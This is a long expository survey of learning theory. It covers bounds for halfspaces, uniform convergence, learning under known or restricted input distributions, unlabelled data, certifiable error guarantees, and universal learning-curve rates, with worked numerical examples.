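Here, a "consistent" classifier is one that makes no mistakes on the sample, which is different from an algorithm being consistent. The right-hand side does not depend on the distribution because the argument about splitting works for any 2m points.

For halfspaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin, G(n) is 2n. The bound then gives 669 examples for ε = δ = 0.05.

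### A proof with two wedges

Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, found a shorter proof for this class, which also gives a much smaller number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every halfspace through the origin of the plane that is consistent with m examples has a true error of at most

ln(2/δ)/m,

whatever the distribution and whichever halfspace of this kind determines the labels.

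Such a halfspace gives the same label to all points in the same direction from the origin, so only the angle of each point matters. On the circle of angles, every halfspace is a semicircle. We can rotate the circle so that the true semicircle covers the angles from 0 to 180 degrees. A semicircle turned anticlockwise from it by t degrees disagrees with it on a double wedge, made up of the angles from 0 to t and from 180 to 180 + t degrees. The double wedge for a larger t contains the double wedge for any smaller t.

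Let W be the first double wedge with probability at least ε. Any anticlockwise turn that gives an error above ε also gives wrong labels throughout W. The resulting halfspace can therefore be consistent with the sample only if no example landed in W, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Clockwise turns have a corresponding double wedge W′, with the same bound. Hence

probability that a consistent halfspace has error above ε ≤ 2(1 − ε)^m ≤ 2·exp(−εm).

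Setting ε = ln(2/δ)/m makes the right-hand side equal to δ, which completes the proof.

For ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is m ≥ ln(40)/0.05 = 73.8, so 74 examples are enough. The general argument required nine times as many because it added up failure probabilities over thousands of labellings, whereas here two events cover every bad halfspace. The shape of the distribution affects only the angles of the two wedges. W is narrower when the data are denser near the true boundary, but its probability is always at least ε. Kontorovich and Larsen also deduce that the largest error among consistent halfspaces is at most 2/(m + 1) on average, or 0.027 for 74 examples.

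### The notched densities with labels

The two notched densities on the interval from 0 to 1 can be used to quantify the difference between the tasks. As before, f has its notch at 1/4 and g at 3/4, each notch is 0.00001 wide, and the sample has 1,000 points. Every algorithm for finding the lowest-density cut is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 0.4975 on at least one of the two densities.

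Now suppose that points to the right of some unknown threshold have label 1 and the others have label 0. A wrong threshold is either too far left or too far right, so the two-wedge argument applies, with intervals instead of wedges. With 95 percent confidence, every threshold consistent with the sample has an error of at most ln(40)/1,000, or about 0.0037. This holds under both f and g, wherever the true threshold is. The learner still has almost no idea where the notch is, but doesn't need to know that to classify accurately. Replacing f by g changes the error of any given threshold by at most the total variation distance, about 0.000005, but it changes the density of the cut at 1/4 from zero to just over 1.

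A two-point argument doesn't work here either. It would require two thresholds that are far apart in error but produce nearly the same labelled data. If the region between them has probability 0.1, each example lands there with probability 0.1, and its label shows which threshold is false. A region that 1,000 examples are likely to miss has a probability of roughly 0.001 or less, so choosing the wrong threshold adds no more error than that. In the lowest-density task, the notch can have arbitrarily small probability while the distance between the two right answers stays 1/2.

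Ben-David and colleagues proved that no fixed sample size is enough even when the error of a low-density cut is measured by probability mass, because the right cut is still defined by its density. A cut's density is the limit of the probability of a strip around it divided by the strip's width, as the width shrinks to zero. The same error in the estimated probability therefore causes a larger error in the density when the strip is narrower. An error of 0.002 in the probability becomes an error of 0.1 in the density if the strip is 0.02 wide, and an error of 100 if it is 0.00002 wide.

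### Halfspaces with an offset

The bound ln(2/δ)/m does not extend to lines that need not pass through the origin. For example, let the data be 200 equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle and all labeled 1. A sample of 1,000 examples misses at least one of these points about 74 percent of the time. Since a line can separate any single point from the others, some halfspace then fits the sample but mislabels a missed point, which gives it an error of 0.005. For lines through the origin, the chance that any consistent halfspace has an error above 0.005 is at most 1.3 percent. The chance is smaller because the sample only needs to hit two wedges to rule out such errors, whereas in the example it must include all 200 points.

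Kontorovich and Larsen used one such circle for every two dimensions. They proved that for any even d and any m > d there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/15, some consistent halfspace has an error of at least

d·ln(m/d)/(144m).

Odd dimensions have a similar lower bound with a smaller constant. Up to constants, these bounds match the general upper bound for consistent classifiers from a class of VC dimension d + 1, so the logarithm is unavoidable for halfspaces with an offset in two or more dimensions. It is also unavoidable for halfspaces through the origin in three or more dimensions, because adding a coordinate that always equals 1 turns a halfspace with an offset into one through the origin in one more dimension.

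The logarithm applies to the worst consistent halfspace, and an algorithm can choose a better one. *On the Complexity of Proper Distribution-Free Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Long and Long, 2020) reports that the linear support vector machine, which picks the consistent hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples, has an expected error of at most (d + 1)/(m + 1) for every distribution, where d is the number of dimensions and m is the number of examples. With ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.011. The paper also proves that no algorithm that outputs a linear classifier can guarantee an expected error much below d/m.

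Even for lines through the origin in the plane, uniform convergence has a small extra cost when halfspaces make mistakes. Kontorovich and Larsen sorted the halfspaces into bands by true error, with each band covering a factor of two, such as 0.125 to 0.25. Within one band, the true error exceeds the observed error τ by at most a constant times

√(τ·ln(1/δ)/m) + ln(1/δ)/m.

For a guarantee that covers all bands at once, ln(1/δ) must grow by a term of order ln ln m, because about log₂ m bands matter and each is another chance for an unusually large deviation. There is also a matching lower bound, so no better proof can remove the term. But ln ln m grows extremely slowly, from 2.6 for a million examples to 3.3 for a trillion.

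### Lower bounds that change the distribution with the sample size

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that distribution-free learning of any class with VC dimension v, including halfspaces, takes at least on the order of v/ε examples to reach error ε. Equivalently, the error after m examples can be of order v/m.

To see why, take v points that the class can label in every way. Give v − 1 of them probability 1/m each and the last point the rest, and toss a fair coin for each label. A sample of m examples misses each rare point with probability of about 0.37, and the algorithm can only guess the labels of those it misses. The expected error is therefore at least about

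0.18·(v − 1)/m.

For halfspaces in ten dimensions, v is 11, so with 1,000 examples the expected error is about 0.0018.

This distribution depends on m. If we keep the distribution built for 1,000 examples and draw 10,000, the sample misses each rare point with probability 0.000045, and the expected error of a consistent halfspace falls to about 0.0000002. To keep the error of order v/m, we have to use a new distribution whose rare points each have probability 1/10,000, which gives an error of 0.00018. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) noted that the bad distributions in their lower bounds also vary with the sample size.

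The proof with the notches also chooses the distribution according to m, but there a narrower notch keeps the failure probability near one half at every sample size. The worst classification error instead shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so a user who can tolerate an error of ε can draw enough samples to stay within ε even under the worst distribution.

For some classes, the error falls exponentially for each fixed distribution, and the v/m bound describes only the worst distribution at each sample size. This is not true of halfspaces. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* (Bousquet, Moran and colleagues, 2022) recovers an earlier theorem that, for every algorithm that learns halfspaces, there is one fixed distribution on which the expected error is at least a constant times d/m for infinitely many m.

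### Averages of real-valued functions

A classifier's error is the expected value of a function that equals 1 where the classifier is wrong and 0 elsewhere. The same question of sample size arises for functions that take a range of values, such as a prediction's distance from the truth. For classes of such functions, the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. At scale γ, it is the largest number of points that can each be given a reference level so that, for every way of labelling the points "above" or "below", some function in the class is at least γ/2 above the level at every point labelled "above" and at least γ/2 below it at every point labelled "below".

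For functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most 10, the dimension at scale 0.1 is 101. A function in this class needs a distance of 0.01 to go from 0.05 above a level to 0.05 below it, and the interval fits 101 points spaced 0.01 apart. The dimension grows without limit as the scale γ shrinks, but it is finite at every positive scale.

In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the fundamental theorem for bounded real-valued functions. All sample averages come within any margin larger than γ of their expected values, with a sample size that doesn't depend on the distribution, exactly when the dimension is finite at every scale above γ. Their sample sizes still contained extra logarithmic factors.

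In October 2026, Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, removed these factors. For functions with values between −1 and 1 and dimension D at scale γ, the number of examples that brings every average within γ + ε of its expected value is of order

(D + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This rate was already known for classes of events, with the VC dimension in place of D. For every γ and D, some class provably needs this many examples. Earlier results had either the same rate with an error larger than γ + ε, or this error with extra logarithmic factors in the rate. In the case with slopes of at most 10, about 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, are enough to bring every average within 0.2 of its expected value, whatever the distribution of the points.

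Aiyer and colleagues applied their theorem to distances between distributions, measured as the largest difference in expected value over a class of bounded functions. If the class has finite dimension at every scale, one can estimate an unknown source's distance from any known model using a large enough sample from the source. Otherwise no sample size is enough for every source, but a user can still choose between two known models. The chosen model's distance from the source is at most three times the other's, plus ε, and no factor below three is possible in general.

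For total variation distance, choosing between the two models requires only one event, the set of outcomes that are more likely under the first model than under the second. The user picks the model whose probability for this event is closer to the event's frequency in the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of examples needed depends only on ε and δ.

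## Learning when the distribution of inputs is known or restricted

A distribution-free bound has to cover the worst marginal distribution over inputs. A user may know the marginal itself or a family that contains it. Knowing the marginal makes some classes of infinite VC dimension learnable. Knowing only the family may not be enough, because a class can be easy to learn under each marginal in the family even though no single sample size works for all of them.

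### Covering a class with a finite list

A user who knows the marginal distribution of inputs can compute the distance between two classifiers, which is the probability that they label a new input differently. A list of classifiers covers a class at scale ε if every classifier in the class is within ε of one on the list. Benedek and Itai proved in 1991 that, under a known marginal, a class is learnable if and only if, for every ε, some finite list covers it at scale ε.

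When inputs in the plane are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, two halfspaces through the origin that differ by an angle t disagree with probability t/π, so 40 evenly spaced halfspaces are enough to cover the class at scale 0.025.

To reach accuracy ε, the user builds a list at scale ε/2 before seeing any labels, then picks the classifier on it with the fewest errors on a labelled sample. The list contains a classifier with error at most ε/2, and the sample only has to distinguish it from those with error above ε. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019), in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning*, restate the resulting bound. For a list of N classifiers, it is of order

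(ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε.

A finite list is also necessary. If none exists at scale 2ε, then for any K we can pick K classifiers one at a time, each more than 2ε away from all earlier picks. The m given inputs can be labeled in at most 2^m ways, so a learner has at most 2^m possible outputs, and each output is within ε of at most one of the K classifiers. If one of the K, chosen at random, determines the labels, the learner succeeds with probability at most 2^m/K, which tends to zero as K grows with m fixed. For example, draw a number uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, and let classifier i report its i-th binary digit. Any two of these classifiers disagree with probability 1/2, so the class is unlearnable even though the user knows the distribution of inputs.

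The theorem also applies to some classes that have no distribution-free bound. One example is the class of classifiers that each assign label 1 to a finite set of points on the interval and 0 to the rest. This class has infinite VC dimension. But if the inputs are uniform on the interval, every finite set has probability zero, so the single classifier "always 0" covers the class at every scale. Uniform convergence over hypotheses still fails, as it does for open sets, because the sample points themselves form a set that has probability zero but contains the whole sample. As Benedek and Itai observed, learning under a known marginal does not require uniform convergence.

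### A hard family of easy marginals

Golovnev and colleagues study inputs that are strings of n bits, where classifier i outputs the i-th bit. Under the marginal P_i, the bits are independent, bit i equals 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit equals 1 with a small probability, say 0.01.

A learner that knows i needs only five labelled examples, however long the strings are. It outputs classifier i if all five labels match bit i, and "always 0" otherwise. If the labels come from bit i, the output is exactly right. If they come from another bit, the learner outputs "always 0", which has an error of 0.01, unless that bit matches bit i in all five examples, which has probability 1/32.

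Now suppose that the learner does not know i and that the strings have 10¹⁴ bits. The labels come from bit i, and ten examples contain five labels of each kind. Each other bit matches all ten labels with probability about 10⁻¹⁰, so about 9,500 other bits match. On a new string, about 95 of these equal 1 whether bit i is 0 or 1, so the learner can hardly tell the value of bit i and errs nearly half the time. Larger samples fail in the same way when the strings are long enough. Golovnev and colleagues proved that without knowledge of the marginal, every learner needs of order log n labelled examples under some P_i. The VC dimension of this class is also of order log n.

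Benedek and Itai conjectured that a class is learnable for a whole family of marginals if, at each scale, lists of bounded length cover the class under every marginal in the family. Dudley, Kulkarni, Richardson and Zeitouni refuted this in 1994. *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar counterexample. Each input is an infinite string of the symbols 0, 1 and 2, and classifier j reports whether position j holds 0. Under the marginal D_i, position i holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every other position j holds 0 or 1 with probability 1/log₂(j + 255) each, and otherwise 2. With infinitely many positions, no sample size is enough to learn the class under every D_i.

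Under each D_i, distant symbols are nearly always 2, so their classifiers nearly always agree, and a list of length of order 2^(1/ε) covers the class at scale ε. But the learner still has to find symbol i. In m examples, symbol j behaves exactly like a fair coin that determines the labels with probability (1/log₂(j + 255))^m. For every m, the sum of these probabilities over j is infinite, because any power of log j grows more slowly than j. So, with probability one, infinitely many other symbols behave this way in the sample.

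A consistent learner still exists. It outputs the first classifier in the sequence that fits all the labels, so it only has to rule out the finitely many earlier ones. The sample size it needs depends on the true classifier's position in the sequence and has no upper limit over the family. The lowest-density cut can also be learned consistently, but no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution.

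Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi strengthened the counterexample in 2013. In their construction, as Mey and Loog (2020) describe it in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, inputs are finite strings of bits, and each classifier again outputs the bit at a single position. Under each marginal, the probability that a bit equals 1 falls quickly when the positions are put in the right order, but this order differs between marginals. A learner that knows the order can ignore all positions that are almost always 0, and then needs at most on the order of 1/ε² + (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) labelled examples. If the learner doesn't know the order, no sample size gives it even a 1 percent chance of an error of at most 0.49 under every marginal.

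### Learning without estimating every error

If all distributions are allowed, a class is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. This equivalence fails for restricted families, even if the learner may use a better estimate than the error rate on the sample. Hopkins and colleagues define a uniform estimator as any rule that uses one sample to estimate the error of every classifier in the class to within ε.

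In their example, each input is a copy of a fixed secret string of n bits, with every bit flipped independently with probability ρ. Classifier i again reports bit i. Let n be 10¹² and ρ be 0.01. The target classifier gives the same label 99 percent of the time, so the learner can output the most common of five labels and have an error of 0.01, except with probability of about 0.00001. But about 100 of the 10¹² bits flip in all five copies. The classifier for such a bit appears to agree with the target when it almost always disagrees, or the reverse, so a rule may estimate its error as 0.02 when the true error is 0.98. Nothing in the sample distinguishes these 100 bits from the rest.

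Hopkins and colleagues combine infinitely many such problems, with n growing and ρ shrinking, into a single learnable problem that has no uniform estimator. They also show that learning requires a weaker property. Any successful learner can be turned into a rule that, for most pairs of classifiers, correctly estimates how often the two disagree, although the rule does not identify which pairs it gets right. This property does not guarantee learning, because the family with infinitely many impostors has it but is not learnable. For any given pair in that family, a few examples show whether symbol i is involved, and this determines the distance between the two classifiers exactly.

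When the input distribution is restricted to a given family, no known criterion characterises learnability as the VC dimension does in the distribution-free case. Lechner and Ben-David proved in 2024 that no VC-type dimension can characterise which families are learnable in a related problem, estimating an unknown distribution from a given family in total variation.

### How much unlabelled data can help

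Unlabelled examples give information only about the marginal, so they can't help a learner more than knowing the marginal would. In 2008 Ben-David, Lu and Pál conjectured that this help is small unless the user assumes some link between the marginal and the labels. They expected that, for each class, knowing the marginal would reduce the number of labels needed on the hardest labelling by at most a constant factor, the same for all marginals. They proved this for thresholds on the line when the density is smooth.

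For classes of infinite VC dimension, the hard families above refute the conjecture. For classes of finite VC dimension d, Darnstädt and colleagues proved a result close to it. If the class contains both constant classifiers, a supervised learner allowed twice the error needs at most of order d·ln(1/ε) times as many labels as a learner that knows the input distribution. The example of n-bit strings, where d is of order log n, shows that the factor can be as large as d.

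Golovnev and colleagues show that if the class contains all possible labellings of the inputs, knowing the marginal can at most halve ε and δ for the same number of labels. Let M be the total probability of the inputs that a sample has missed. A supervised learner that fits the sample has an error of at most M. If fair coin tosses decide the labels, any other learner, even one that knows the marginal, has an error of at least M/2 with probability at least 1/2.

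Larger gains require a link between the marginal and the labels, such as the assumption that the boundary between classes follows a low-density cut. Mey and Loog retell an example by Partha Niyogi in which all inputs lie on an unknown closed curve in the plane. One arc of the curve has label 1, and the rest has the other label. If the learner knows the curve, it only has to find the two points where the label changes. If it doesn't, the class of possible labellings has infinite VC dimension, because any finite set of labelled points lies on some closed curve that has all the points labelled 1 on a single arc and the others outside it.

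Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, argue that many such positive results compare the two kinds of learner unfairly. Some give the semi-supervised learner the exact marginal, while others let the set of allowed distributions change with the sample size. They propose fixing the family of distributions in advance and setting the number of unlabelled examples as a function u(ℓ) of the number ℓ of labelled ones. Unlabelled data then help if they make the worst-case error fall at a faster rate as ℓ grows.

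Under these conditions, unlabelled data cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable. If a semi-supervised learner succeeds with ℓ labelled and u(ℓ) unlabelled examples, a supervised learner can succeed with ℓ + u(ℓ) labelled ones by ignoring the labels of u(ℓ) of them. In the example of the 10¹⁴-bit strings, bit i is almost certainly the only one that equals 1 at least 14 times among 50 unlabelled strings, and five labels are then enough. But the number of unlabelled strings needed grows with their length, so no fixed number is enough for all lengths.

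Göpfert and colleagues also give a small example in which unlabelled data do help. There are two possible inputs, and each has label 1 with probability equal to its frequency, so an input with frequency 0.51 has label 1 with probability 0.51. The best classifier labels the more common input 1 and the other 0, and the learner can identify the more common input without labels. With ℓ labelled examples alone, the worst-case excess error is of order 1/√ℓ, but a further ℓ² unlabelled examples reduce it to order 1/ℓ. For 1,000 labelled and a million unlabelled examples, the two errors are about 0.03 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

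The example depends on the frequency and the label noise being equal. Suppose instead that the more common input has label 1 with probability 0.9, no matter how small the difference in frequency. The two frequencies can be so close that no fixed number of unlabelled examples is enough to tell which is higher, yet choosing wrongly adds 0.8 to the error. In a version of the problem where noise and frequency vary separately, unlabelled data do not improve the rate of 1/√ℓ.

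### Guarantees that a sample can certify

In 2011 Darnstädt and Simon called a supervised learner "smart" if, for every marginal, it does nearly as well as the best learner designed for that marginal. They showed that some learner meets this standard for most marginals, as measured by a prior distribution over marginals that the user fixes in advance. Because of the hard families, no learner can meet it for all marginals.

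According to Dughmi and Pour (2026) in *Relatively Smart*, some marginals look the same in a sample but require different learners. A learner designed for one marginal may do badly on another that looks the same in the data. The user then has no grounds for trusting the learner's guarantee for the first marginal, even when it holds.

They formalise this with a certifier, a function that takes an unlabelled sample and outputs an upper estimate of a learner's error. The certifier must be sound, meaning that its expected output is at least the learner's expected error under every allowed marginal and for the worst labelling in the class. An error is certifiable for a marginal D if some learner designed for D has a sound certifier whose expected output on samples from D is at most that error.

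Their example is the majority rule, which always predicts the most common label in the sample. The inputs are n points, and the class consists of all labellings in which at most √n points have the rarer label. If n is a million, at most 1,000 points have the rarer label. If all points are also equally likely, the rule has an expected error of at most 0.002 after one labelled example.

The rule's error rises to 1/2 if the marginal is uniform on only 2,000 points, half of which have the rarer label. A sound certifier must therefore output at least 0.5 on average under this marginal. But ten draws from a random set of 2,000 points look exactly like ten draws from all million points unless a point repeats, which has probability at most 2.25 percent. So with ten examples, the certifier's expected output under the uniform marginal on all million points must be at least 0.477, although the true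 error is below 0.002.

With more examples, the certifier can count repeated points. Among 3,000 draws from a million points, about 4.5 pairs coincide, compared with about 2,250 pairs when the draws come from 2,000 points. Dughmi and Pour state that certifying an error of order 1/√n requires at least order √n examples. Here that is on the order of 1,000 examples, although the rule itself needs only one.

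### The price of matching certifiable guarantees

Dughmi and Pour call a supervised learner relatively smart if it competes with every certifiable error rather than every achievable one. They proved that every class has such a learner, with no restriction on the marginal, if the sample size is roughly squared. Given e·m²/η labelled examples, where e is about 2.72, the learner's expected error is at most e times the best error certifiable with m examples, plus η. For example, if an error of 0.01 is certifiable with 100 examples and η = 0.01, the learner's expected error is at most 0.037 with 2.7 million examples.

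The proof treats a sample as a population, as Müller and colleagues did. The sample is a pool of c·m² inputs drawn from the marginal D. A certifier cannot distinguish m draws from the pool from m draws from D, except with probability at most 1/(2c). Since the certifier must also be sound on the pool, its expected output under D is at least the best possible learner's error on the pool, minus a term of order 1/c.

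The learner in the theorem is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced. For any pool of inputs, it minimises the worst-case leave-one-out error, the fraction of inputs a learner mislabels when it knows the labels of all the others. Dughmi and Pour show that with about as many labelled examples as there are inputs in the pool, its error is at most e times the best possible error on the pool. Setting c = e/η gives the theorem.

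They also proved that, without knowing the distribution, no learner can in general do much better than squaring the sample size needed when it is known. Their construction uses a very large collection of sets of n points, any two of which share only a small fraction of their points. For each set S, the class contains one classifier with random-looking labels on S and a constant label elsewhere. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from S. A learner that knows S has only to decide whether the labels follow the classifier for S or are nearly constant. This takes few labels, and the learner can certify its error with slightly more than √n examples. A learner that does not know S needs nearly n examples, because any smaller sample fits many sets in the collection and leaves the labels of the unseen points undetermined.

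When the marginals are restricted to a family, for some families no learner is relatively smart, and enlarging the family can make the task easier or harder. This is because a certifier has to be sound for every marginal in the family, so the certifiable errors change with the family.

In a September sequel, *Relatively Smart II*, Dughmi and Pour (2026) proved that ERM is also relatively smart with a sample of order m². Their proof counts possible outputs, as Benedek and Itai did to show that finite lists are necessary. If m examples certify a small error, then a list of at most 2^(m+1) classifiers covers the class on a random pool of order m² inputs. The list is short enough for a sample of order m² to check every classifier on it at once.

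They also proved that the extra examples need no labels. A semi-supervised learner can compete with the best certifiable error using m labelled examples and of order m² unlabelled ones. However, this learner may be impractical to compute. Some algorithms have access to the class only through a routine that returns a classifier with the fewest errors on any given data. Such an algorithm needs nearly m² labelled examples, even when given the exact marginal, unless it calls the routine more than polynomially many times. In the proof, the class contains one random classifier hidden among many nearly constant ones. The routine breaks ties in favour of the nearly constant classifiers, so it almost never returns the hidden one.

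### Testing the assumption and working without it

Certifiers resemble the tests in testable learning, a framework that Rubinfeld and Vasilyan introduced. The user designs a test and a learner for one convenient marginal, such as a Gaussian. The test must accept data from that marginal, and the learner must succeed on any marginal whose data the test accepts. The framework is about the agnostic setting, because in the realizable setting the user can check the learner's error on fresh labelled data.

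Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari proved in 2023 that the sample size for testable learning depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class under the assumed input distribution. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best classifier in the class can match fair coin-toss labels on m random inputs. Testable learning is possible exactly when this match falls to chance level as m grows, which is also the condition for uniform convergence under that distribution.

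The class of finite sets shows why a known marginal is not enough here. Under the uniform distribution on the interval, "always 0" is as good as any classifier in the class, even in the agnostic setting. But a test with 1,000 examples cannot distinguish the interval from a pool of 100 million points drawn from it, so a test that accepts data from the interval must also accept data from the pool. If coin tosses determine the labels on the pool, some finite set fits all of them without error, while a learner that has seen 1,000 labels errs on nearly half of the pool. The Rademacher complexity of the class does not shrink as the sample grows, because finite sets can match any labels on any number of distinct points.

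A learner can sometimes exploit a restricted input distribution without testing for it or identifying it. Many fast algorithms assume that features are independent. In *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2025) extend such algorithms to inputs that a decision tree of depth d splits into groups, with independent features within each group. For example, medical measurements might be independent among patients of the same sex and age group but not in the whole population. With n features, the extended algorithm uses 2^O(d) · poly(n) examples and takes n^O(d) time.

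An earlier method recovered the tree first, which required a source that supplies examples from any group the learner requests. Blanc and colleagues proved that no algorithm can recover the tree from ordinary random examples, because such an algorithm would yield a test of uniformity better than any possible test. Their algorithm instead considers all candidate trees, trains the original algorithm separately on each group, and keeps the combined classifier with the fewest errors on fresh labelled data. The true tree is among the candidates and gives an accurate classifier, so the selected classifier is also accurate, even if its tree is wrong.

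### Better estimates than the observed frequency

When any distribution is allowed, an estimator can estimate the probabilities of all events in a class only if the observed frequencies can too. When the distributions are restricted, other estimators can succeed where observed frequencies fail.

A square grid has a million rows and a million columns, and a class contains every event made up of exactly one cell from each row and each column. If all cells are equally likely, each event has a probability of one in a million. With probability at least 99 percent, a sample of 100 cells has no two in the same row or column. Some event in the class then contains the whole sample, so that event's observed frequency is 1.

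Holzman, Moran and Shlimovich (2026), in *Uniform Laws of Large Numbers in Product Spaces*, avoid this by splitting the sample. They take the rows and columns that occur in the first part and form a smaller grid of all cells where these cross. They group events that contain the same cells of the smaller grid and choose one representative from each group. They then use the representative's frequency in the second part as the estimate for every event in its group. With enough examples, events in the same group have nearly equal probabilities, and there are only finitely many representatives, all chosen before the second part is used.

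The method works for inputs with d coordinates as long as the coordinates are not too strongly dependent. Any event with at least a given probability must still have at least some fixed positive probability when each coordinate is redrawn independently from its own distribution. Pairs of Gaussian variables satisfy this condition if the absolute value of their correlation is at most some constant less than 1. The relevant quantity is the linear VC dimension rather than the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points differing in only one coordinate that the class can label in every possible way. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension because they can pick out any subset of points on a circle, but their linear VC dimension is only 2 because a convex set meets a line in an interval.

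Holzman and colleagues proved that, for a class of finite linear VC dimension g, one sample size is enough for all distributions that meet the condition with the same minimum probabilities. When the coordinates are independent, this sample size is of order (d²/ε²)·(g + ln(1/δ)). For d = 2, g = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives about 8,000 examples, ignoring constants.

Observed frequencies can be poor estimates of probabilities even when the user knows the distribution exactly. Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke (2025), in *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*, start with examples that each consist of infinitely many independent tosses of fair coins. As with the endless strings of Devroye and Györfi, in a sample of any finite size some coins show heads every time, so their observed frequency is 1 instead of 1/2. An estimator that ignores the data and reports 1/2 for every coin is exactly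 right.

Each distribution in a family assigns a list of probabilities to the coins. Suppose that for every ε there is a sequence of candidate lists such that every true list is within ε of some candidate at every coin. The estimator goes through the candidates in order and rejects any that is too far from the observed frequencies on the first m coins, where m is the sample size. A wrong candidate differs noticeably from the true list at some coin, so a large enough sample rules it out. The estimates therefore converge for every distribution in the family, but the speed depends on how many candidates come before a good one and which coins rule out the bad ones.

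If finitely many candidates are enough for every ε, one sample size works for the whole family. For instance, if 1,000 candidates come within 0.01 of every possible list, about 58,000 examples are enough for the largest error over all coins to average at most 0.07.

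## Learning curves for one fixed distribution

One can allow all distributions, rather than restricting them, and ask how the error falls for each one as the sample grows. The expected error for a fixed distribution, as a function of sample size, is called a learning curve. Practitioners estimate it by training an algorithm on larger and larger sets from one source and testing it on held-out data. A distribution-free bound describes only the upper envelope of all such curves, and a single curve may lie far below it.

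### The envelope and the curves below it

Suppose that inputs are either common or rare. Common inputs have label 0, and all rare inputs share one label, chosen by a fair coin flip. If rare inputs have probability p, a sample of m examples misses them with probability (1 − p)^m, in which case the learner can only guess their label. Its overall expected error is p(1 − p)^m/2.

| Probability of rare inputs | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
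|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.0000013 | below 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0018 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 0.00018 |
| Worst p for each sample size | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.00018 |

For each fixed p, the error eventually falls exponentially with the sample size m. The error in the last row falls only like 1/m, because the worst p is about 1/m and so changes with m.

Antos and Lugosi raised this criticism in the 1990s, objecting that the worst distribution "may be different for each n", where n is the sample size. Bousquet and colleagues add that a practitioner never observes the envelope, because that would require measuring learning curves for many distributions and keeping only the worst error at each sample size. They also cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s, in which errors fell much faster than distribution-free theory predicts.

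### Three possible speeds

A class of classifiers is learnable at the universal rate R if one algorithm has, for every realizable distribution P, an expected error of at most C·R(cm) after m examples. The constants C and c may depend on P.

Bousquet and colleagues proved that every class of at least three classifiers has one of three optimal rates, which is e^(−m), 1/m, or arbitrarily slow. In the arbitrarily slow case, some algorithm's error tends to zero for every P. But for any algorithm and any sequence R(m) that tends to zero, there is a fixed P for which the error exceeds a constant multiple of R(m) at infinitely many sample sizes.

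Finite classes have the exponential rate. Let ε₀ be the smallest error above zero that any of the N classifiers has under P. A classifier with an error of at least ε₀ fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε₀)^m. The probability that any such classifier fits the sample is therefore at most

N(1 − ε₀)^m.

If a finite class H contains a classifier with zero error, let ε₀ be the smallest nonzero error of any classifier in H under the fixed distribution. The probability that at least one classifier with nonzero error makes no mistakes on n independent examples is at most |H|e^(−ε₀n), where |H| is the number of classifiers. If none does, a learner that picks a classifier with no mistakes on the sample has zero error. With 1,000 classifiers, ε₀ = 0.01 and 2,000 examples, the bound is about 0.000002. With ε₀ = 0.0001, it stays above 1 until about 69,000 examples.

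Thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/m. The class of all (measurable) functions requires arbitrarily slow rates.

The VC dimension does not determine how fast the error falls for a fixed distribution. For example, suppose the points are divided into separate blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every classifier that assigns 1 to some subset of a single block and 0 to all other points. The VC dimension is infinite because the blocks can be arbitrarily large, so no distribution-free bound on the sample size exists. But a learner can predict 0 everywhere until it sees a point labeled 1, which identifies the block and leaves finitely many classifiers. The error therefore falls exponentially with sample size for each fixed distribution.

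### Littlestone trees and VCL trees

What separates the three cases is whether certain infinite trees exist. A Littlestone tree has one input at each node and two branches below it, one for each label. Every finite path down the tree must agree with some classifier in the class. For thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1, the first three levels can look like this:

```
                    1/2
               1 /       \ 0
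              1/4         3/4
            1/   \0     1/   \0
          1/8    3/8  5/8    7/8
```

A label of 1 at 1/2 means the threshold is at or below 1/2, so the next question is about 1/4. A label of 0 leads to 3/4. There is always another point between any two different numbers, so the tree continues forever.

This tree shows why thresholds cannot have a rate faster than 1/m. A fair coin toss at each node determines a path, and the distribution gives probability 1/2 to the first node on the path, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third and so on, with labels that follow the path. A sample reveals the path only down to its deepest example. With 1,000 examples, the twelfth node has probability 1/4,096, and the sample misses it and everything below it with probability 0.61. The learner can then only guess the label there, so this node alone adds about 0.000075 to the expected error. In general,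 the expected error is at least 1/(32m), and Bousquet and colleagues show by averaging over paths that some single path gives an error at least this large for infinitely many m.

Thresholds at whole numbers have no infinite tree. For example, if the point 50 is labeled 1, only finitely many thresholds remain, so that side of the tree must end. Finite trees of every depth exist, but they do not prevent an exponential rate.

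If the class has no infinite tree, some learner that predicts labels one at a time makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that fits the class. To get an exponential rate from this learner, Bousquet and colleagues divide part of the sample into batches, run the learner on each, and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The batches must be large enough that most of these classifiers have zero error, and the size needed depends on P. The algorithm estimates that size by testing classifiers from batches of different sizes on the rest of the sample.

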